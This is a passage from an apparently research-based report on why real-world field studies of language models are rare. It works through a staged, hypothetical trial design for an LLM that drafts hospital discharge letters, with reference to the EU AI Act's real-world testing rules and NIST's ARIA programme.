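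Regulation and the scarcity of field evidence may also reinforce each other. Someone who assesses AI systems for part of Britain's National Health Service told Reiter that the lack of proper trials is a major barrier to adopting them. If hospitals wait for trials before installing a system, and researchers need an installed system to run a trial, it is hard for either to start. Reiter notes that Article 60 of the EU's AI Act makes some allowance for this by lifting many of the act's restrictions while a system is being tested in real conditions.

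Researchers can't study use that isn't happening or that they aren't allowed to see. The review of building energy found no LLM in routine operation, so it could not have found a study of one. In education, most of the new studies in the update by Walker and colleagues took place in colleges and universities rather than schools. Only five of the 28 new studies of tools for students were in American schools. This is probably because academics have university students close at hand, while a study in a school has to involve parents, teachers and administrators, though Walker and colleagues do not give a reason.

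### Slow and uncertain answers

A researcher who has the money, partner and permissions may still get an unclear result. In the AI Consult trial, the events that matter most to patients were so rare that measuring the tool's effect on them might have taken more than 100,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues also note that an LLM that advises on every kind of illness has no obvious single outcome to measure, a problem that more patients would not solve. Blood pressure would be a good measure for a tool that treats high blood pressure, but it would miss most of what a general-purpose tool does. A broad measure such as "treatment failure" covers everything but includes many events that no advice could have changed.

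Productivity poses a similar problem. Mohamed and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of it for software developers. A common framework has five parts, including satisfaction, communication and the quality of the result, and only 15% of the studies they reviewed looked at more than three of them. Laboratory researchers can give everyone the same task and time it, but developers in a company do different tasks and share the work, which may be why field researchers so often resort to asking people how productive they feel.

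The models also change faster than researchers can publish. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. Their results came out on 26 June 2026, more than eleven months after the last patient enrolled. By July 2026, OpenAI was publishing scores for GPT-5.6. The researchers call their result a "temporal benchmark", a record of what one model did at one time, and expect newer versions to reason better.

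Artsi and colleagues call this problem "version lag", and the dates leave little doubt that it exists. It is harder to tell whether it stops people from starting field studies. A funder might well hesitate to pay for a study of a model that nobody will be using when the results arrive. But some findings can still apply after the model is replaced. For example, clinicians in Kenya often left warnings unresolved until colleagues coached them, and the same could happen with a much better model.

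Readers need to know what the researchers tested to judge how far an old result still applies. Ko and colleagues found full details of the model version in only 23% of reports. Full details included facts such as whether the version had changed during the trial, so some of the other reports may have named the model. Only 27% gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Without it, another team can't repeat the trial even if the same model is still available.

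Field evidence is scarce partly because some researchers can no longer find people willing to work without a language model, as METR discovered with its programmers. This problem is well documented for that group, but so far it is mostly a prediction for others. In the AI Consult trial, 51 clinical officers worked without the tool, and about half of the doctors in other medical trials have also worked without a model.

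In education, access is a bigger problem than refusal, because students in a control group can open a free chatbot at home. One study described by Walker and colleagues compared two kinds of exercise instead of using a control group. After ChatGPT's release, students on a mathematics platform spent less time on practice problems written in text, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. They also did worse on the text problems in supervised tests. The comparison is ingenious, but it is valid only if nothing else changed for one kind of problem and not the other.

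### Secrecy and habit

Companies could produce most of the missing evidence because they have the users, the records and the ability to randomise. However, Reiter lists permission to release the data among the requirements for a published field study, and a company may have good commercial reasons to refuse. Competitors could learn what to copy from a test showing that a new model increases sales, and customers would have a reason to leave if a test showed no benefit. METR (2025) describes its freedom from such constraints as a key benefit of being an independent non-profit.

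This is evidence about METR's position rather than about what companies withhold. Secrecy is hard to document, and its importance is still an inference from the fact that companies run thousands of tests and publish few of them. Secrecy also can't be the whole explanation, because some companies publish their results and then hardly discuss them.

Of the 45 papers that Reiter found, only 14 gave the field results at least half a page and a table or figure. The 2024 paper on finding delivery addresses, for instance, describes its tests on stored data in detail, but reports in only a few sentences that, in live use, the system made deliveries 14.68% more precise and reduced delivery defects by 8.79%. It leaves out so much about the live test that readers can't tell how to interpret those figures. Reiter finds fewer failed deliveries far more impressive than a better score on a test set, and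 concludes that the authors evidently disagreed.

Reiter's preferred explanation for such brief accounts of field trials is that researchers in language processing don't regard field results as the important part of a paper. Secrecy is another possible explanation, since a company could allow its researchers to publish a percentage but not the sales figures behind it. Lack of space does not explain the brevity, because medical journals print shorter papers with fuller accounts of their trials.

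The habit of laboratory testing grew out of research on speech recognition and machine translation, which advanced for decades by having every group run its system on shared test sets and compare scores. This method made progress visible and gave newcomers a fair chance against famous laboratories. It suits field studies badly, because two systems in real use usually serve different people with different requests. A researcher who has spent a year measuring one system in one hospital has no score to compare with anyone else's. Many researchers and doctoral students have also told Reiter that nobody taught them how to evaluate a system in use.

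A survey supports part of this account. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier research by Zhou and colleagues, who interviewed 18 people working on text generation and surveyed 61. They found that 77% evaluated systems mainly to report results in academic papers, not to decide what to deploy. The sample was small, and the survey took place before LLMs became widespread, so people who build products today may have different priorities. Their methods may not be better, however. In a later study that the paper also cites, only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% said they chose their measures ad hoc.

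Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, trace the problem to what researchers think they are evaluating. Most evaluations assess a model's outputs, such as whether an answer is correct or a summary complete. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility instead, which they define as the change in what a person can do after using the system for some time. By this definition, a model that writes a student's essay may have excellent outputs but negative utility, if the student becomes worse at writing without it. They describe 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which benchmark results were good but use was disappointing. These cases illustrate the gap but can't show how common it is.

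Reiter considers culture more fundamental than the practical obstacles. This is plausible for language processing, where even researchers who had field results gave them little space in their papers. Culture explains less in medicine, where researchers have long regarded the randomised trial as the best evidence that a treatment works, yet only 19 of 4,609 studies were randomised trials with patient data. One reason may be that anyone with a list of questions and a chatbot subscription can finish an exam-style study in days, and a journal may publish it. The large number of such studies lowers the share of trials, however many trials there are.

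### Work that belongs in the laboratory

Reiter thinks some papers that propose a system for real use should report what happened when people used it, so that others learn which approaches are useful. Reiter does not think most papers need a field study, so a low share of them is not in itself a failing. Papers on theory, on how to model language, or on human cognition have no deployed system to study, and early or speculative work isn't ready for a field study. Reiter notes that medical researchers, too, mainly use trials in papers meant to guide practical decisions.

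By that standard, the industry track is a fairer test than the whole archive, because its papers cover practical applications and many of their authors work for companies. Even there, only ten of 122 papers, about 8%, included impact data. The argument that theory needs no field study explains most of the gap between 0.1% and 100%, but it does not explain the industry track's 8%.

Safety is another reason to begin in the laboratory. Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, reviewed 31 studies from 2023 to 2025, of which 21 used written cases or invented patients and ten used real clinical data. In one study of blood infections, 13% of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the experts'. Most of the errors were failures to order a heart scan for patients who might have had an infected heart valve or blood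 vessel. The researchers were able to find this fault without treating anyone on the models' advice, which would have been unsafe. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but it is still sensible to test them in the laboratory first.

This argument justifies starting in the laboratory but not stopping there. It has also weakened as people have adopted the models without waiting for trials. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about a headache already does so outside a laboratory, so withholding a field study of a widely used system does not protect anyone from it.

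The share of field studies can also mislead, because it depends on how many other studies researchers publish. If they published twice as many exam-style papers next year, the share would fall even if the amount of field evidence stayed the same. A hospital needs to know whether there are good field studies of the kind of tool it wants to buy. For the notes program, there is more evidence than a reader would expect from the percentages. Of the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues found, 12 concerned clinical documentation or other administrative support. These are enough to be useful to a hospital, but too few to cover every type of clinic, language and model.

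### How one trial included 106,000 women

None of these obstacles rules out a large trial of AI in medicine. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists used AI to help read mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. The AI analyses images and is not a language model. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, with no difference in false alarms.

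This trial was more than ten times as large as the one in Kenya, and about the size that Agweyu and colleagues considered infeasible. Several features of breast screening probably made a trial this large possible, although the trial can't show which mattered most.

The Swedish researchers could study the large numbers of healthy women who were already coming in for the same screening examination. In Kenya, assistants had to approach patients one by one, and most of these patients were ill and all had different complaints.

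The AI also changed only how the X-rays were read, so women in both groups had the same appointment and the same X-ray. Two radiologists still read the images of women in the control group, who therefore gave up nothing they would otherwise have had, whereas programmers in METR's experiment had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. Because the reading method could differ from one woman to the next, the Swedish researchers could randomise individual women and avoid the precision lost by randomising clinicians.

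A missed cancer is a much clearer outcome than a consultation that could have gone better. A breast cancer diagnosis between two screenings counts against the method that read the woman's last image, although some of these cancers will have grown since. The researchers had to wait for such cases to appear, but they did not need a panel to judge whether each woman's care had been appropriate.

The health service also had a practical reason to want an answer. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the full results. A reduction that large would be worthwhile even if the AI found no more cancers, provided it did not miss more.

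This trial showed that AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening, but even with 106,000 women, it could not establish that fewer women were later diagnosed with a cancer that screening had missed. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some uses of language models share the features that made the trial feasible. A website that already receives millions of visitors can randomly assign them to different chatbots and record who buys something, and the reception desks in the review by Artsi and colleagues handled a steady flow of patients with similar needs. The notes program falls between these and AI Consult. A hospital could switch it on for some consultations and off for others, and its computers may already record how long doctors spend writing. But the effects of a poor note, if there are any,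 are harder to identify than a missed cancer. They may appear months later in another department, where nobody would think to trace them back to the note.

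## How should a study choose its design?

Most hospitals can't run a trial with 106,000 participants, and many questions don't need one. The design should follow from what the researcher wants to claim. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, recommends starting from the patient outcome that a tool should improve and working backwards to the tests. The same reasoning works for more modest claims.

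| Claim | Least demanding design that can support it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | An answer-key test, or blinded ratings where no key can define a good output | Whether people would catch its mistakes |
| People do the task better with the model | A controlled experiment in which some people, chosen at random, use it on set tasks | Whether they would do so on a busy day |
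| The service gets better results | A field experiment that measures those results | Whether another service, or a later model, would do as well |

If random assignment is impossible, a staggered rollout can support the last claim, but less firmly.

### Twenty clinics and six months

Suppose a hospital group with 20 clinics has six months to find out whether an LLM that drafts discharge letters helps. A discharge letter tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which drugs changed and what should happen next. The clinics send about 3,000 a month. The group hopes to show that with the tool, letters go out sooner and take less staff time, with no loss of accuracy. That is a claim about the service, so it needs a field experiment, but a tool that makes up drugs in its letters should be ruled out before the experiment starts.

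| Stage | What the group does | Result that would stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-key test (weeks 1–2) | The tool drafts letters for 200 past patients | Drafts omit or invent drugs and allergies more often than doctors' letters do |
| Clinician ratings (weeks 3–4) | Doctors rate drafts and real letters without knowing which is which | Raters would refuse to rely on more than 5% of drafts |
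| Silent run (month 2) | The tool drafts a letter for every current patient, and no clinic sees it | More than 5% of drafts fail or arrive late, or errors are clearly more common than in the test |
| Pilot (month 3) | Doctors in two clinics correct and sign the drafts | Doctors leave most serious errors in, or take longer than before |
| Randomised rollout (months 4–6) | The other 18 clinics get the tool in random order | A safety check finds more harmful letters with the tool, or the final results show no worthwhile saving |

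These thresholds are only examples. The group should fix its own before it sees any results, while nobody has a reason to move them.

### Checking the drafts

The answer-key test depends on where the key comes from. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which examines corrections to LLM-drafted discharge summaries, uses the clinician's own text as ground truth. Its annotators accept an added detail only if that text supports it. But clinicians in a hurry leave things out, so a draft would lose marks for correctly including an allergy the clinician forgot. It would be better to have someone compile the key by listing the drugs, allergies and follow-up appointments from each patient's full record.

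Scores based on similar wording are less useful because they can miss a wrong dose. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (Rodrigues and Lopes, 2025) used such scores, among others, to compare five models that developers have since replaced. A clinical expert also read the summaries and found those from the commercial models useful in practice.

For the ratings, the group could copy a study at a Dutch university hospital. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from one week in April 2025. Each pair had one summary by a physician and one by GPT-4o. Two blinded clinicians rated both for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both kinds of summary.

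GPT-4o's summaries were less complete but more concise than the physicians', a difference that matters to patients but cancelled out in the total scores. Both raters would have trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries in routine use, but only 85.3% of GPT-4o's, and both rejected 3.1% of GPT-4o's. With 292 summaries, the 95% interval around that 3.1% runs from about 1.6% to 5.7%, so a similar result would not clearly pass the 5% limit in the table. The group should therefore set its limits on completeness and trust, not on the total.

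The sample may also have been unrepresentative. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients that week, but only 300 had a finished letter from a physician. If doctors finish the simple letters first, the study tested the tool on easier cases than it would handle in practice.

### The silent run

In a silent run, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the tool works on current patients' data as they arrive, but the staff treating them never see its output. *The silent trial* describes a silent run of an AI system (not a language model) that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The system was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction above one without. The AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent run, which is no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and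 the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-run data.

Discharge letters could fail in a similar way. A stored record contains everything that was eventually filed, but the surgeon's note may still be missing when the patient leaves. A draft written then would lack facts that the same tool found easily in the answer-key test. A silent run also counts the cases where the tool produces no draft. In the Dutch study, the tool failed to produce a summary in six of 300 cases, and Mehri and colleagues left those cases out of their comparison.

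Silent runs are fairly easy to get approved. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that local managers at a British hospital trust could approve a silent run of an AI system for chest X-rays as a service evaluation because it changed nobody's care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that ethics review in the United States is likely to be quicker for silent runs, but the reviewers must still decide whether the system is a medical device.

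Researchers have no agreed way to conduct these runs. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was true of the patients at the site. An international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide. For now, the group has to settle some questions itself, such as what to do when a reviewer notices that a silent draft mentions an allergy missing from the real letter. The reviewer should tell the clinic, even though the run is then no longer completely silent.

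### The pilot

Nobody has used the tool up to this point, so the group doesn't know whether doctors will correct its mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out similar stages for a tool that helps choose heart drugs, and recommends watching at this stage for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it.

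The group can measure how often doctors catch errors by keeping each draft alongside the letter the doctor signed. Two clinics would produce about 300 letters in a month. If 10% of the drafts contain a serious error, reviewers would have about 30 errors to follow. That is enough to show whether doctors catch most of them or hardly any, but not whether they catch 70% or 80%. The pilot is also too small to show how much time the tool saves, and it has no control group.

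### Giving clinics the tool in random order

The group couldn't train 18 clinics in one week anyway, so it can choose their order at random. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. In the invented results below, six more clinics start every three weeks, and the group measures the share of letters sent within a day.

| Weeks | Clinics with the tool | Letters on time with the tool | Letters on time without it |
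|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0 | – | 60% |
| 4–6 | 6 | 72% | 64% |
| 7–9 | 12 | 76% | 68% |
| 10–12 | 18 | 80% | – |

Comparing clinics within the same weeks gives an effect of 8 percentage points for the tool. A before-and-after comparison would give 20 points, but that includes improvement the tool didn't cause. Clinics still waiting for it were improving by 4 points every three weeks, perhaps because managers had started paying attention to late letters.

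Random order stops managers from starting with the keenest clinics, as they could in an ordinary staggered rollout. It doesn't remove chance differences between 18 clinics, so the group should include both large and small clinics in each batch. The comparison also ends in week 10, too soon to show long-term effects.

Six months is enough to measure writing time and late letters, but not readmissions. Detecting a fall in readmissions from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 patients in each arm by the formula used for AI Consult, even before allowing for clustering. If the rollout goes well, the group can say that the tool saves time, but not that it reduces readmissions.

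### When nobody can be refused the tool

If every doctor already has access, the group can randomise encouragement instead. It might offer training and weekly reminders to a random half of the doctors. Suppose 70% of the encouraged doctors then use the tool, compared with 40% of the others, and the encouraged doctors spend an average of 1.5 minutes less on each letter. Dividing 1.5 by the 0.3 difference in use gives a saving of 5 minutes per letter for doctors who use the tool only because of the encouragement. Doctors who would have used it anyway may save more or less.

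A training session that also taught doctors to write shorter letters would distort this figure. With a 30-point difference in use, the design also needs about 11 times as many doctors (1 / 0.3²) as a trial in which everyone follows their assignment. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, free access to Claude Code raised the share who used AI for data analysis by only 7 points, a difference that would require about 200 times as many people. Encouragement therefore can't solve the problem in a study like METR's, where nearly everyone already wants to use AI for everything.

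### When the model changes during the trial

A hospital may be unable to keep the same model for six months. In the Dutch study, the hospital's record-system supplier chose the model, and the researchers could not replace it or publish the prompt.

The group can write rules for updates into the trial's protocol. These could require the supplier to announce each new version and the group to repeat the answer-key test on it. If the new version makes no more serious errors than the old one, every clinic with the tool would switch to it on the same day. The trial then measures the effect of a tool maintained under those rules, which is closer to what the group would be buying than one frozen version. It can't give a precise result for each version, because each runs for only a few weeks. If the supplier can run both versions at once, randomising clinics between them would show whether the new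 one is better.

### Checking thousands of letters with a few doctors

The rollout would produce far more letters than doctors could check. An LLM judge could score them all, but its errors would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, removes this bias with the same kind of correction that Hullman and colleagues favour for simulated participants. It adds the average error of the machine's scores on a small human-checked sample to their average on a large one. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the formula as

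estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here f is the machine's score, X̃ᵢ is one of the N letters that only the machine scored, Xᵢ is one of the n letters that both scored, and Yᵢ is the doctor's score for that letter.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 3,500 letters written with the tool as lacking an important fact. Doctors check another 200, chosen at random, and find such a gap in 18 (9%). The judge flags 22 of the same 200 (11%), including 17 of the doctors' 18. The judge's figure is 2 points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 2% = 10%.

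The 200 letters the doctors checked would alone give an estimate of 9%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 13%. The combined estimate has an interval from about 7.4% to 12.6%, which is as precise as if doctors had checked about 460 letters. If the judge and the doctors had disagreed on 24 letters, 12 in each direction, the combined estimate would have been less precise than the doctors' estimate alone.

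*PPI++* (2023) solves that problem by multiplying the machine's scores by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. With a weight of 0, the machine's scores have no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's scores are biased. It also notes that with a well-chosen λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human scores alone.

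The method can't correct mistakes in the human scores. If doctors who read only the letter overlook a missing allergy, the estimate won't include it. The checked letters must also come from the same population as the rest, because a correction calculated in one clinic may be wrong in another, or after the model changes. The group should also calculate the correction separately for letters written with and without the tool, because an LLM judge may overrate text from a related model. Even a perfect estimate of how many letters have gaps would not show whether the gaps harmed patients.

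### Rules for testing in real conditions

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act allows developers to test high-risk AI systems in real conditions before selling them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, it has applied since 2 August 2026. It originally covered only listed sensitive uses, such as law enforcement and border control. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it to include high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a also lets member states permit such tests for another group of products, which now includes machinery.

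The conditions, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, would shape any trial that falls under them:

- The developer must submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The test may last six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.
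- Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system recommends.
- The developer is liable for any damage.

Six months would be long enough to study the letters, but even twelve would be too short for a slow disease. The consent rule could be harder to meet, because if patients count as participants, a rollout that covers every discharge would need consent from each of them.

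Article 60 probably wouldn't apply to the letters, though. It covers tests before a product goes on sale, and Mehri and colleagues say their tool is not a medical device under European rules because it supports documentation rather than diagnosis or treatment. A tool that also recommended changing a patient's drugs might well be a medical device. Either way, the group would have to follow data protection law and any national rules on ethics review.

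The main requirements for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 for the sensitive uses and in August 2028 for the regulated products. Until then, developers may see little reason to use the testing route.

### NIST's field testing

The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests applications at three levels. In model testing, NIST sends the application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for ordinary purposes. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) reports on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations.

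NIST's "field testing" is a laboratory evaluation with users, not a field study, as this report uses those terms. Testers were told to plan a meal or a trip, or to find out about a television series without learning the ending, and then filled in a questionnaire. NIST itself describes the conditions as "pseudo-real world".

Field testing can reveal risks that fixed prompts miss. NIST (2025) gives example scores out of 10, where higher means more risk. A television application scored 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in field testing, while a meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing. Each application's overall score is its worst result at any level of testing, which suits a programme that looks for risks. The levels used different prompts and different numbers of conversations, so real users don't account for all of the differences in scores.

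NIST has returned to laboratory testing with its newest programme. It tests models on data that developers can't see, starting with image analysis, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

### What a study should report

Medical researchers have reporting guidelines for each step of a clinical study of AI. DECIDE-AI covers early studies in which clinicians use a system, SPIRIT-AI covers plans for trials, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomised trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, researchers following SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI should describe the inputs a system needs, how it fits into the work, how people interact with it, and how the researchers will handle errors and updates.

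In *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs*, Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2024) propose guidelines for software engineering research. They ask researchers to report what the model did in the study, its exact version and settings, the date, and the prompts and how they developed them. They also recommend having people check at least some of the outputs, and repeating the study on an open model because companies withdraw commercial ones. Adding an open model is easy in a benchmark but rarely practical in a hospital, which would have to install a second tool just for comparison.

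These guidelines make a study easier to judge and repeat, but a complete report doesn't make the design suitable. Mehri and colleagues followed DECIDE-AI and described their settings in detail, but their study can't show whether the tool saves doctors time.

### The case against going step by step

Running the study in stages delays any benefit from the tool. If the tool saves 5 minutes per letter and the group sends 3,000 letters a month, three months of preliminary stages would mean losing the chance to save about 750 hours of doctors' time. But if 3% of the drafts are unusable and doctors miss a third of those, an immediate launch would send out about 30 bad letters a month. Doctors also write some bad letters without the tool, so the increase would be smaller than 30. The group needs at least the ratings and the pilot to compare the harm from launching immediately with the time lost by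 waiting.

Several stages in a row can also reject a good tool. If each of the four stages before the rollout has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, a good tool has a 34% chance of being rejected before the rollout (1 − 0.9⁴). Early results only roughly predict benefit in real use, so the early limits should reject a tool for dangerous faults but not for slightly disappointing average results.

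Withholding a useful tool from a control group is harder to justify when the tool might prevent deaths than when it saves typing. Introducing the tool to clinics in random order largely solves this problem here. The last clinics wait nine weeks, as some would have had to anyway while others were trained. If the safety check showed a large benefit early, the group could bring the remaining start dates forward.

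The group can also save two weeks without skipping any checks. If the silent run starts in week 3, as soon as the tool passes the answer-key test, the doctors can rate its drafts about current patients instead of drafts from old records. Their ratings would then cover the letters that the tool has to write while notes are still missing.
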